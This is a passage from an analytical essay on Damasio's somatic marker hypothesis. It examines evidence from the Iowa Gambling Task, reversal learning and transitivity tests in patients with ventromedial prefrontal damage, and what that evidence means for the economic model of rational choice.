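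Either way, the state occurs as she imagines the outcome and marks it as bad. It works as an alarm if she notices it, and can still bias her against the deal if she doesn't, perhaps through a chemical messenger such as dopamine. She rejects the option, or becomes less inclined to choose it, before she has calculated anything, then weighs the pros and cons of what is left. Damasio thinks the markers also help her keep the important facts in mind as she weighs them.

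A patient with vmPFC damage would remember the loan and could explain why such loans are risky, but the memory would not bring back the bodily state. The options would then look about equally good, and the patient would have to compare all their possible outcomes by logic alone. Damasio expects this to be slow and error-prone, which fits a man who could not pick a restaurant. He adds that random and impulsive choice is "a related pattern", which fits the same man's building partnership better. But a hypothesis that allows for both endless deliberation and rash decisions is hard to refute unless Damasio also specifies when to expect each, and he does not.

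Antoine Bechara, who worked with Damasio at the University of Iowa, helped turn the hypothesis into a criticism of economics. According to *The role of emotion in decision-making* (2004), most theories of choice assume that people decide by some kind of cost-benefit analysis of future outcomes, and largely ignore emotion. In 2005 Bechara and Damasio presented the hypothesis in an economics journal as "a neural theory of economic decision", arguing that sound decisions depend on prior emotional processing.

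Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis is a claim about how people manage to decide, so it counts against the picture of economic man as someone who calculates instantly, but not against a theory that only requires choices to be coherent. Damasio also keeps a place for cost-benefit analysis, because he thinks the markers only shorten the list of options a person has to analyse.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

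Damasio's group began by testing whether the patients' bodies still responded to emotional things. Emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly, which makes their skin conduct electricity better. The researchers measured this while people looked at neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes responded to the disturbing pictures. Patients with vmPFC damage did not, although they responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath. But the group had selected only vmPFC patients who also made bad decisions in life, so the experiment could not show whether people with similar damage and good judgement would have responded.

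To link the missing responses to decisions, the researchers needed a task that the patients would fail. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced one, now known as the Iowa Gambling Task. Players get a $2,000 loan in play money and try to make as much profit as possible by drawing cards from four identical-looking decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. Players can switch decks at any time, and they don't know that the game will end after 100 cards.

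| Deck | Pays per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,250, spread over five cards | –$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250, on one card | –$250 |
| C | $50 | $250, in frequent small amounts | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250, in rarer, larger amounts | +$250 |

At these rates, someone who took all 100 cards from A and B would lose $2,500, which is $500 more than the loan, while someone who took them all from C and D would gain $2,500. Players cannot work out the exact gains and losses as they play. The Iowa group asked some healthy people with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, and even they could not give a net figure for each deck.

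In the first study, 44 healthy people and six patients with vmPFC damage played the game. The healthy people tried all the decks, gradually moved towards C and D, and settled on them about halfway through. The patients kept choosing mostly from A and B, lost the entire loan and had to borrow more. Until then, no laboratory test had detected the trouble that was obvious in these patients' lives.

The group then measured skin conductance in seven patients and 12 healthy people during the game (*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes*, 1996). The patients responded normally when they lost money, but they never developed the responses that healthy players began to show in the few seconds before taking a card from a bad deck. Those anticipatory responses grew as the game went on. Damasio thought they were part of an early alarm that starts in the vmPFC. He found it less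 plausible that players first work out which decks are bad and then react to what they know, partly because the responses seemed to come too early.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) examined this timing in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*. They stopped the game after 20 cards and then after every ten, and asked players to say all they knew and felt about it. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by about card 50 and could explain the game by about card 80. The researchers reported that, before having even a hunch, these players had begun to favour the good decks and to sweat before taking bad cards. Some healthy players chose well without ever working out the game, while several patients worked it out but kept choosing badly. The researchers concluded that without such unconscious biases "overt knowledge may be insufficient to ensure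 advantageous behavior".

### How much do healthy players know?

Tiago Maia and James McClelland suspected that the Iowa group's questions were too vague, because people asked to say what they know about a game may leave out anything they are unsure of. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (2004), they had 20 students answer the original questions while playing and another 20 answer a detailed questionnaire. The second group had to rate every deck, estimate what it paid and the frequency and size of its losses, and name the deck they would choose if they could use only one from then on.

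Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice. Because of the order of the cards, A and B are the better decks early in the game, so they counted a choice as good if the player picked one of the two decks that had done best for that player so far.

The original questions produced much the same results as the Iowa group had found. With the new questions, most players could already identify a good deck when first asked, after 20 cards. Players who chose well could nearly always give figures that would have justified the choice. The exceptions were a few early choices that looked like luck, one player who seemed to be picking at random, and another who had explained in words what was wrong with the bad decks. Overall, the students were better at saying which deck was good than at choosing it.

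If healthy players know this much, we don't need unconscious markers to explain why they play well. Maia and McClelland did not claim to rule markers out, since players may have come up with their figures only when asked. They also did not measure skin conductance, so the bodily response might still have come before the knowledge.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that they had never claimed markers must work without knowledge of which decks are good. They cared whether an emotional signal accompanied that knowledge, and they cited the patients who knew the good decks and still chose badly as examples of what happens without one. They thought the students' results supported them too, because the students' choices had also lagged behind their knowledge.

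Maia and McClelland (2005) had a simpler explanation for the lag. A player who is still unsure about the decks should sometimes try one that looks worse, to learn more about it. They also reanalysed their data and found that by card 50, at least 80 per cent of the students knew that the $50 decks were better. The Iowa group had no statistically significant evidence that players responded more strongly to the $100 decks before that point. So the students' knowledge came early enough to have caused the bodily responses.

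But Maia and McClelland had tested only healthy people, and the patients are harder for them to explain. Bechara and colleagues pointed out that if the sweating comes from knowing which decks are bad, patients who know should sweat too. Maia and McClelland suggested that the damage might stop knowledge from affecting both behaviour and the body. That would explain the results as well as Damasio's theory does, though neither side had tested it.

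Researchers also disagree about what the sweating means. The bad decks lose money on average, but their payoffs also vary more. In 2002 Tomb and colleagues changed the game so that the good decks had the larger swings. Players then responded more strongly before taking cards from the good decks, which they preferred. This suggests that skin conductance reflects how uncertain the next card is rather than how bad it is. Damasio's group replied that players in the changed game might have had a positive bodily reaction. But skin conductance looks the same for positive and negative reactions, so players would need some other signal to know whether to take the card or avoid it. Maia and McClelland noted that Damasio's group had not found one.

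### Unlearning the early cards

Deck B pays $100 on every card, so a player is $900 ahead after nine cards, but the tenth also carries a $1,250 penalty that leaves the player $250 behind. In the discussion printed with Damasio's 1996 paper, the psychologist Dorothy Bishop pointed out that everyone starts by preferring A and B. She asked whether the patients might fail because they could not drop this preference. Damasio said that was conceivable, but he was more intrigued that the patients did not change course when they realised they were losing. He added that most patients who failed the game could learn simple conditioned responses normally.

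Other researchers had already found the kind of difficulty Bishop had in mind. In 1994 Edmund Rolls and colleagues showed patients one of two patterns at a time on a touch screen. Touching one pattern earned a point, and touching the other lost one. Once the patients had learned this, the researchers switched which pattern earned the point. Patients with damage to the underside of the frontal lobes could say that the rule had changed but kept touching the wrong pattern. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later found the same problem with reversal in patients who had damage only to the vmPFC and had learned the original rule normally. In both studies, the patients who did worse at reversal also had more trouble in daily life.

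In their 2005 paper, Fellows and Farah reordered the cards in the Iowa game so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The vmPFC patients played this version about as well as healthy people. If the patients fail because they have no somatic markers, they should have failed this version too, since the decks have the same payoffs and players still have to learn from experience which ones to avoid.

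Bechara and colleagues argued that a person needs an emotional "stop" signal to give up a response that is no longer rewarded, so a problem with reversal would be a problem with markers. This is possible, but Maia and McClelland saw no need for the signal to involve the body. The vmPFC connects directly to the striatum, a deeper structure that helps select actions, and damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also makes reversal difficult. Rolls thought it would be noisy and inefficient for the brain to send a signal out through the body and then read it back. This is a good objection to the body loop but a weaker one to the "as if" loop.

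Bechara and colleagues also had evidence against the reversal explanation. Many vmPFC patients, including Elliot, do very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which also requires them to abandon a rule that used to work. Maia and McClelland answered that the card test requires switching between features, such as from colour to shape, and that this ability depends on the outer side of the frontal lobes.

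The patients also don't play quite as one would expect of people stuck in a habit. Bechara and colleagues report that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy players do, but return to it sooner and more often. Julie Stout and her colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the patients' choices and found that their choices depended more on the latest outcome than on the whole record. So the patients may respond well to a loss at first but give it too little weight a few cards later.

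People can also fail the game for reasons that have little to do with emotion. In *Decision-making processes following damage to the prefrontal cortex*, Manes, Sahakian and colleagues compared damage to different parts of the region and found that patients with damage only to the upper outer part also played badly. Bechara and colleagues accept this finding and attribute it to these patients' poor working memory. So we can't conclude from a low score alone that someone lacks emotional signals. Messimeris and colleagues also find the task hard to interpret because it mixes certain payoffs, uncertain payoffs and apparent reversals.

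Results from people with frontotemporal dementia, which gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes, are no easier to interpret. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies of patients with the form that mainly affects behaviour. In one, patients who did well on standard tests played the later part of the Iowa game as badly as patients who did poorly on those tests. In another, patients whose general abilities were fairly intact played about as well as healthy people. In a different game, where players earn money by pumping up a balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts, patients stopped earlier than healthy people did, so they were not simply reckless. The disease affects much more than the vmPFC, so these studies are better evidence about whether the Iowa game is useful for diagnosis than about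 whether Damasio is right.

### Are the patients insensitive to the future?

The Iowa group had considered that the patients might be too attracted by rewards, too little affected by punishments, or insensitive to future consequences of either kind. To decide between these explanations, the group changed the game so that the punishments were immediate and the rewards unpredictable, and the patients did badly again. Neither a craving for reward nor indifference to punishment would explain this, so the group concluded that the patients were insensitive to the future and that immediate prospects guided their choices.

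Maia and McClelland object that the original game does not involve the future in this sense. When a card carries a penalty, the player pays it straight away. A card from A or B loses $25 on average and a card from C or D gains $25, so even someone who cared only about the next card should prefer C and D. The player has to learn an average from uneven results, which is different from giving up something now for something later.

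A direct way to test impatience is to have people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Economists say that someone who needs a large premium to wait discounts the future steeply. Leland and Grafman (2003), in *Experimental Tests of the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, asked 17 men with vmPFC damage and 27 healthy people to imagine they could have a sum between $100 and $2,000 today. They then said how much they would want instead if they had to wait a week, six months, a year or six years.

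For $100 delayed by a year, the median healthy person wanted $200 and the median patient wanted $500. By this measure the patients seemed much less willing to wait, but by the geometric mean, an average that takes every answer into account, they seemed more willing than the healthy people. Across all the sums and delays, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The patients also seemed fairly willing to wait for pleasures other than money. Offered a free dinner at a French restaurant this weekend or next, 11 of 17 patients wanted it this weekend, as did 17 of 25 healthy people. Leland and Grafman then asked people to rank plans for five weekends that contained the same good and dull activities in different orders. Half of each group consistently favoured the plans that saved the best weekend for last. Three of the 14 patients who gave usable answers, and one of the 24 healthy people,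 consistently favoured having it first.

The patients did not seem especially fond of risk either. In nine choices between gambles with the same average payoff, such as a 45 per cent chance of $2,000 and a 90 per cent chance of $1,000, the median patient took the riskier gamble four times and the median healthy person five times.

The groups were so small that the patients could have been noticeably more impatient than healthy people without the difference reaching statistical significance. Other studies of discounting after vmPFC damage have produced conflicting results, perhaps because, as Messimeris and colleagues suggest, the patients' answers vary more from one occasion to the next. If so, a small study's result would depend partly on chance.

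Damasio could reply that imaginary money on a questionnaire is a poor test of his hypothesis. He expects missing markers to do little harm where a situation has few emotional associations, and Leland and Grafman told people every sum, delay and probability, so nobody had to learn anything from experience. This is a fair defence, but it limits what he can claim about the patients. If they can weigh money next year against money today when someone sets out the terms, they are not insensitive to the future in general, and their trouble must be in using what they know or have learned when they make a choice.

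### If the body is not involved

In the discussion of Damasio's 1996 paper, the neuroscientist Barry Everitt asked whether interfering with players' bodily responses would change how they gambled. Damasio expected little effect, because adults mostly use the "as if" loop, which bypasses the body, though he allowed that damage to the spinal cord or the nerves might have some effect. His answer means that finding little effect would not refute the hypothesis, but it also weakens the skin conductance evidence. If players can choose well without bodily changes, the sweating may be a by-product of the process that guides them.

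Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence reviewed the theory in 2006. They found that the evidence for it came largely from the Iowa game, and that very little of that evidence showed that feedback from the body caused people to play well. Bechara and colleagues had answered a similar complaint in 2005. They said the main evidence had always been the patients, who had intact intelligence, little emotion and poor judgement, and that the game came later.

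However, patients can lose two abilities at once without one loss causing the other. Maia and McClelland point out that vmPFC injuries cover a region that anatomists divide into nearly a dozen areas. One of these areas might produce bodily responses while another guides choices. Researchers had found such a division in the amygdala, where one part produces bodily and reflex responses and another controls learned actions, but nobody had yet looked for one in the vmPFC.

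Even if Maia and McClelland are right that the bodily signals play no role, there is good evidence that the patients have trouble keeping track of what things are worth. Messimeris and colleagues report that people with vmPFC damage can usually learn which of several things reliably brings a reward, but that in nearly every study they are slow to revise what they learned when the rewards change. In one experiment, patients ate a food until they no longer wanted it, then kept choosing the images they had learned to associate with it.

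The same patients do not necessarily lack feeling. In one gambling experiment, people with vmPFC damage said they were as pleased as anyone else to win money, and their bodies responded normally. They also responded normally to losing money in the Iowa game. They seem to lack a way to carry the experience of an outcome over into the next decision. Damasio thought something similar was wrong with Elliot, but this explanation does not require the signal to come from the body, or the person to feel anything when choosing.

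It is also less of a challenge to economics than Bechara and Damasio suggest. Economists take an agent's utility function as given, so their theory already allows for a patient who calculates perfectly from out-of-date valuations and chooses badly as a result. But an economist who wants to describe real people can't assume that intelligence is enough to keep people's valuations up to date, because several of the Iowa patients knew which decks were losing them money and kept choosing them.

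## Do the patients choose coherently, and what would that show?

In economic theory, an agent can want anything, as long as its choices fit a single ranking. If the patients' choices do not fit one, the patients fail the economists' standard, and their troubles are no argument against it. But if their choices do fit, a person can meet the standard and still live as badly as Elliot did. Since 2007 researchers have tested directly whether patients' choices fit a single ranking, mostly by having them choose between things like paintings and chocolate bars.

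### The money pump

The best-known argument for coherence is the money pump. Suppose the traveller who prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Prague and Prague to Lisbon would pay £1 to swap a ticket for one to a preferred city. The traveller starts with a ticket to Prague. A dealer offers Rome for the Prague ticket and £1, then Lisbon for the Rome ticket and £1, then Prague for the Lisbon ticket and £1. The traveller accepts every offer and ends up with a ticket to Prague again, £3 poorer, and the dealer can start over.

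In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) tell a similar story about a ticket tout and a music fan whose favourite singer keeps changing. They add that someone caught in such a cycle makes no progress towards any goal.

The argument shows that an agent who acts on cyclic preferences one at a time can be guaranteed to lose money and get nothing for it. The traveller could avoid this by spotting the pattern and refusing the third swap. But that means turning down a preferred city at a price worth paying, and so no longer acting on one of the three preferences.

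Coherent preferences do not guarantee that an agent's ends are worth having. If a gambler consistently ranks betting above food, and food above rent, no one can drain his money through a cycle of trades, but he can still lose it quickly by betting. Elliot lost his savings in one bad investment, without any such cycle.

The argument also doesn't show that an agent must be able to compare everything. Suppose Carla can't rank a nursing job against a career in music. She doesn't think they are equally good, because if she did, an extra £500 a year for nursing would decide it, and it doesn't. She might therefore give up the better-paid nursing job for music, and later give up music for nursing at the original pay, since neither option seems worse to her than the one she is giving up. She would then have lost £500 a year. She can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option she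 has already given up. This rule makes her choice depend on her past as well as on what is now on offer, which some people will find odd, but it doesn't require her to rank nursing against music.

Elliot's hours of comparing restaurants look more like Carla's problem than the traveller's. But a gap in a ranking needn't stop anyone from acting. Carla can simply pick one of the jobs, which Elliot could not do with the restaurants.

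### Testing a shopper

Economists usually test coherence by looking at what people buy. Suppose apples cost £1 and pears £2, and a shopper spends £10 on two apples and four pears when four apples and two pears would have cost £8. The next week the prices are swapped, and the same shopper spends £10 on four apples and two pears when two apples and four pears would have cost £8.

In the first week the shopper could have bought the cheaper basket and spent the remaining £2 on another pear. If more fruit is always better, this would have been better than the cheaper basket alone, but the shopper still chose the more expensive basket. So the first week's purchase reveals that u(2,4) > u(4,2), where the numbers in brackets are apples and pears. By the same reasoning, the second week's purchase reveals that u(4,2) > u(2,4), so no utility function fits both purchases.

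The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictions like this one. If the shopper's purchases show, directly or through a chain of other baskets, that basket A is at least as good as basket B, the shopper must never buy B when A costs less. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) explains why economists rely on this axiom, citing Sydney Afriat's theorem that a set of purchases fits a well-behaved utility function if and only if it satisfies the axiom.

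Economists also measure how badly a shopper fails. One of the most popular measures, again from Afriat, depends on how much money we must suppose the shopper was willing to waste. In the fruit example, the contradiction disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80 per cent of what the shopper spent. The shopper's choices are therefore consistent with maximising utility while wasting up to a fifth of the budget.

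The axiom applies to all the purchases together, as if the shopper had one utility function throughout. Someone who loved pears in the first week and apples in the second would also violate it, even though each week's choice made sense at the time.

Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, used this test on people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a slightly wider area than the vmPFC. Participants chose between bundles of real food, and the patients were more likely to violate the axiom than people without this damage. Camille and colleagues concluded that the area plays a critical role in choosing what one values most.

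Their result has the same ambiguity as the fruit example, so that conclusion, though natural, may not follow. A patient might fail because their choices were never based on a ranking, or because the ranking changed from one choice to the next.

### Choosing between pairs

In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah looked for cycles more directly by asking people to make hypothetical choices between famous people, between colours and between foods. Patients with vmPFC damage violated transitivity more often than healthy people, but patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes did not.

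Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, repeated the test with 15 vmPFC patients, eight patients with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. This time the categories were fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies. The researchers left out famous politicians because people might already have strong opinions about them. Each category had 12 items, and participants saw every possible pair once, making 66 choices per category and 330 in all. The instructions did not mention consistency.

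The researchers ranked each person's items by how often that person had chosen them, and counted an error whenever someone chose a lower-ranked item over a higher-ranked one. The vmPFC patients made more errors than either other group, and those two groups had similar results. Patients with damage on both sides averaged 40 errors in 330 choices, compared with about 24 for those with damage on one side. With only five patients in each subgroup, this difference could easily be due to chance.

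Everyone also did three tasks with right answers, such as picking the longer of two lines or the older of two men. The groups did not differ significantly on these, so the patients' trouble was not simply carelessness or poor eyesight.

The patients chose as quickly as healthy people did and, like them, took longer when two items were close in their ranking. Nothing like Elliot's two hours of deliberation appeared in this task, where patients only had to touch one of two pictures and were told to be quick.

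These studies are not fully independent, because seven of the 15 patients had also taken part in the food-bundle study and three had been in the 2007 study. The findings still held when the researchers left out those three.

### Cycles or changes of mind?

Yu and colleagues objected that nobody can tell a truly cyclic preference from a wavering one by counting cycles. A calculation shows why. Suppose two people both rank three chocolate bars A, B, C. The first follows this ranking 90 per cent of the time on each pair, and the second only 70 per cent. If each sees every pair once, a cycle can arise in two ways. The person may pick A over B, B over C and C over A, or make the opposite choice every time. If the choices are independent, the chances of a cycle are:

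- First person: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- Second person: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The second person produces more than twice as many cycles, yet neither has a cyclic preference. Researchers have to offer the same pair many times to find out whether someone really prefers C to A.

Yu and colleagues did this with 13 vmPFC patients, 10 patients with frontal damage elsewhere and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Like Elliot, six of the vmPFC patients had had a tumour removed. The others had had strokes, aneurysms or bleeding around the brain. People chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar and between gambles. In each category, five items made ten pairs, and each pair came up 15 times. The researchers chose items that people tend to like about equally, and gave all the gambles the same average payoff. They also kept repeats of a pair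 apart and spread the choices over two days for nearly everyone, to make people less likely to repeat an answer from memory.

They then compared the choices with a model in which a person always follows some transitive ranking but may follow a different one each time. The model allows any mixture of rankings, but it still limits how often a person can make each choice:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

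This holds because every ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C. Suppose someone picks A over B 90 per cent of the time, and B over C 90 per cent of the time. Both preferences must then hold together at least 80 per cent of the time, so the person must pick A over C at least that often. Someone who picked A over C only 10 per cent of the time would score 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1, or 1.7, and fail.

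The 13 vmPFC patients were each tested on three categories, and none of the 39 tests showed a statistically significant violation. One of the 30 tests on the other frontal patients did, as did five of the 60 on healthy people, nearly all of them in choices between gambles. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone could produce about six violations in 129 tests, so these results don't show that healthy people are less coherent than the patients.

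Yu and colleagues call their result "unambiguous evidence" that the patients' preferences are transitive. It is good evidence against strong, stable cycles, but the test is easier to pass than that phrase suggests. Only about 5 per cent of all possible patterns of choice pass, yet someone who decides every choice by tossing a coin would pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. So would someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, because switching evenly between the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B can produce that pattern. Passing therefore shows that each choice could have come from some transitive ranking, but not that the person has one ranking overall. The test is also easier to pass for people who choose erratically than for people who choose decisively.

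The patients did not choose at random, however. One of them rejected the same artwork at least 93 per cent of the time, whichever of the other four it was paired with, but wavered between those four. Another was less decisive about all the artworks, and picked the one they generally preferred in each pair 53 to 73 per cent of the time.

The researchers measured this wavering by fitting a model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up, with random noise at every step, until there is enough to decide. The noise averaged 0.12 for the vmPFC patients, 0.09 for healthy people and 0.07 for the other frontal patients. No other part of the model differed between the groups, including how fast evidence built up. When they chose against their own usual ranking, the vmPFC patients took 4.8 seconds on average and healthy people took 6.4, as one would expect if noise had pushed the patients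 to decide early.

Yu and colleagues also counted cycles as the earlier studies had, using a second set of items for which people saw each pairing only once. Of the vmPFC patients' choices, 9.9 per cent were cyclic, compared with 5.7 per cent of healthy people's. This suggests that these patients were much like those in the earlier studies, and that the earlier cycles also came from wavering.

But the patients with other frontal damage also made more cyclic choices than healthy people, at 9.1 per cent. Earlier studies had found the problem only after vmPFC damage. Yu and colleagues think the gambles may explain the difference, because other parts of the frontal lobes are involved in decisions about risk. They also point out that these patients were no noisier in the repeated choices, and that none of them individually made significantly more cyclic choices than healthy people, whereas three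 of the vmPFC patients did. Even so, the result weakens the case that unstable preferences are found only in people like Elliot.

Other evidence suggests that vmPFC patients do not always waver more. People are more likely to choose an option the longer they look at it. Vaidya and Fellows (2015), in *Testing necessary regional frontal contributions to value assessment and fixation-based updating*, tested 33 people with frontal damage and 27 healthy people, and found that this bias was stronger after damage to the upper inner part of the frontal lobes. The same researchers later reported that vmPFC damage had not made people's choices between artworks more random. Messimeris and colleagues conclude that any inconsistency after vmPFC damage is small, and that the patients still decide readily.

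Unstable preferences can lose a person money even if they are never cyclic. Someone who picks a favourite 60 per cent of the time will answer differently on two occasions 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), compared with 18 per cent for someone who picks it 90 per cent of the time. A dealer who came back every day could charge the first person £1 for each change of mind, even if that person's ranking was transitive every day. The money pump is therefore as much an argument for stable preferences as for transitive ones. But few people would pay £1 to swap one chocolate bar for another they like about as much, so the wavering in these experiments would not cost the patients much.

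### What goes into the ranking

A person can rank options consistently and still leave out something important. *Under construction* (Vaidya and Fellows, 2020) reviews two studies in which vmPFC patients seem to have done this. When choosing between politicians, the patients gave less weight than other people to how competent the candidates seemed, but about the usual weight to how attractive they were. When judging art, they gave less weight to emotion but relied as much as anyone on simpler qualities such as visual balance. Their judgements were still reliable. Every test in this section would miss such an omission. Someone who always votes for the better-looking candidate, for example, never violates transitivity.

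Vaidya and Fellows suggest that people have to put the neglected qualities together from simpler clues. To see that a painting is sad, for instance, a viewer may have to combine the expressions on people's faces with what is happening around them.

Gabriel Pelletier and Fellows tested this idea in an experiment published in 2019, which also forms a chapter of Pelletier (2020), *The role of the ventromedial frontal lobe in assigning value to objects*. They used invented objects called fribbles, which have a body and four appendages that can vary in shape. In one condition, two of the appendages each had their own price, and people could add the two to work out the object's value. In the other, the price depended on the combination of two appendages, so people couldn't work it out from either one alone. People can value chocolate and peanuts in either way. Some like each separately, while others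 find the two together worth more than the sum of the parts.

Twelve vmPFC patients, 12 patients with other frontal damage and 24 healthy people learned the prices by watching mock auctions. They continued until they could reliably pick the more valuable of any two objects they had studied together. Then they chose objects to keep, knowing the researchers would sell these at the end and pay them up to $7.

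The vmPFC patients learned the prices about as well as everyone else. They also chose well when they could add up the values of an object's parts. But when value depended on the combination of parts, they picked the more valuable object less often than either of the other groups.

The evidence that the patients can add up the parts but can't judge the whole is weaker than it looks. A deficit in one condition and no clear deficit in the other do not prove that the two conditions differ. When Pelletier compared them directly, the difference between the groups did not depend significantly on the condition. The groups also did not differ in a smaller comparison that matched the two conditions for difficulty. The patients may have had some trouble with both. A later brain-scanning study supports the original idea, since the vmPFC of healthy people was more involved in judging value when the combination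 mattered.

If the idea is right, it could help explain why some of the patients' worst decisions concern people. Pelletier cites a 2018 study by Bowren and colleagues in which vmPFC damage impaired decisions about potential spouses but not about houses. He suggests that we judge other people more as wholes, as we do with faces. This would fit Elliot's second marriage and his choice of business partner, although in both cases his family and friends had already put the clues together for him.

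In *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, Perkins and Rich (2025) recorded from neurons on the underside of the frontal lobes while monkeys chose between options with several attributes. The neurons responded to the value of whichever attribute the monkey was looking at, regardless of the option's other attributes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the region specializes in valuing combinations of attributes. However, the monkeys were shown each attribute as a separate cue, which may have encouraged them to compare the attributes one by one. The finding doesn't count against revealed preference theory, which concerns only the choices.

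### When there are more than two options

Researchers can detect another kind of incoherence only by offering at least three options, rather than pairs. Someone who prefers soup to salad may order fish on learning that the restaurant serves it, but should not switch to salad, because the presence of fish is irrelevant to whether soup is better than salad. This condition differs from the independence axiom for gambles.

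Noonan, Chau and colleagues, in *Contrasting Effects of Medial and Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Lesions on Credit Assignment*, gave people three options that paid off with different probabilities. Patients with vmPFC damage chose more randomly than healthy people when one of the alternatives was valuable but irrelevant to the decision. Patients with damage further out on the underside of the frontal lobes did not, but they had trouble working out which of their choices had earned them a reward. Noonan, Walton and colleagues had earlier found much the same division in macaques, in *Separate value comparison and learning mechanisms*.

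The tests by Yu and colleagues could not have picked up this problem, because they never offered a third option. The finding fits unstable preferences better than cyclic ones, because choices became more random rather than reliably switching from soup to salad. It also suggests that the instability gets worse when other attractive options are available. Elliot usually had a whole town's restaurants to consider, so laboratory tests with two pictures may make patients like him look steadier than they are.

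### Is incoherence the deficit?

A defender of the economic standard can argue that the patients' difficulties come from incoherent choices. The patients violate the revealed-preference axiom more often, waver more between the same options and are more easily distracted by irrelevant ones. Small inconsistencies could also add up, because a person needs to want much the same thing from day to day to finish anything. A man who sorts a client's papers by date, then thinks size would be better, then relevance, may have a transitive ranking at every moment and still get nothing done.

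The small size of the effect weakens this explanation. Healthy people also make cyclic choices, yet most of them keep their jobs. To support the explanation, researchers would have to show that the patients who waver most over chocolate also manage their lives worst. Instability also doesn't fit Elliot's most expensive mistake, since he went into the building partnership against repeated advice and did not keep changing his mind.

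The other possibility is that the patients remain largely coherent in small choices, and that good judgement depends on something else. For example, the voters who overlook competence would not choose better by choosing more consistently. The design of the tests also fits this reading, because they supply the options and the stopping point, as did the tests that Elliot passed.

This second reading seems closer to the truth, but it does not show that any patient was both perfectly coherent and living badly. Yu and colleagues chose their patients by where the damage was, while Damasio's group had often chosen patients who also made bad decisions in everyday life. Some of Yu's 13 patients may have been living quite well. And someone whose preferences among paintings are transitive could still be incoherent about marriage, savings or work, where no one can offer the same choice 15 times.

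## Are the patients closer to Homo economicus than healthy people are?

In *Descartes' Error*, Damasio described a traditional ideal, "high reason", in which a person keeps emotion out of a decision, works through the consequences of each option and weighs the benefits against the drawbacks. He associated this strategy with Kant and remarked that it is closer to how patients with prefrontal damage decide than to how healthy people do. Writers usually bring up patients like Elliot to show instead that real people are far from economic man. Tolone (2021), in *If Economic Theory Met Neurosciences*, uses Damasio's comparison against the economic theory of rational choice and argues that decisions without emotion are short-sighted.

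Damasio did not mean this as praise, since he expected calculation alone to be slow and error-prone. His remark concerns only how the patients decide, but their choices could also resemble economic man's by being more selfish than healthy people's or less prone to bias. In the transitivity tests by Yu and colleagues, healthy people's preferences were just as transitive as the patients' and more stable. In some other experiments, however, patients have done better than healthy people.

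### Taking bets that others refuse

Damasio describes a patient with vmPFC damage who was driving on icy roads. Other drivers braked in panic on a patch of ice and skidded. The patient remembered that braking was wrong and drove calmly across.

Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, tested whether a lack of emotion could also help people financially. Most people turn down a single 50–50 chance of winning $200 or losing $150, although it is worth $25 on average. The same reluctance may explain why many people invest in bonds even though shares have historically paid much more. If this reluctance comes from emotion, people with blunted emotions should take more of these bets and end up richer.

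Each player started with $20 in play money and would get a gift certificate for whatever was left at the end. In each of 20 rounds, the player could keep $1 or invest it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails paid $2.50, so an invested dollar returned $1.25 on average. Someone who invested in every round had about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with less than $20.

The researchers compared 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, 7 patients with damage to the upper outer part of the frontal lobes, and 19 healthy people. All three groups invested readily at first, but only the patients with damage to emotion areas continued to do so. They invested in 83.7 per cent of rounds overall, compared with 57.6 per cent for healthy people and 60.7 per cent for the other patients. The gap was widest after a loss, when healthy people invested 40.5 per cent of the time and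 the patients with damage to emotion areas 85.2 per cent.

Ordinary caution does not explain why healthy people stopped investing. A cautious agent whose utility is the square root of its money would still invest a dollar when it has $20, because investing gives an expected utility of ½√19 + ½√21.5, or about 4.50, while keeping the dollar gives √20, or about 4.47. Losing a dollar barely changes this calculation. The healthy players seem to have let the last toss influence their choice, although it had no effect on the next one.

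The patients also earned more than healthy people, averaging $25.70 against $22.80, but some of the difference was luck. Someone who invests in 83.7 per cent of rounds should expect to finish with about $24.20. Patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes invested slightly more often than healthy people but earned less, at $20.07.

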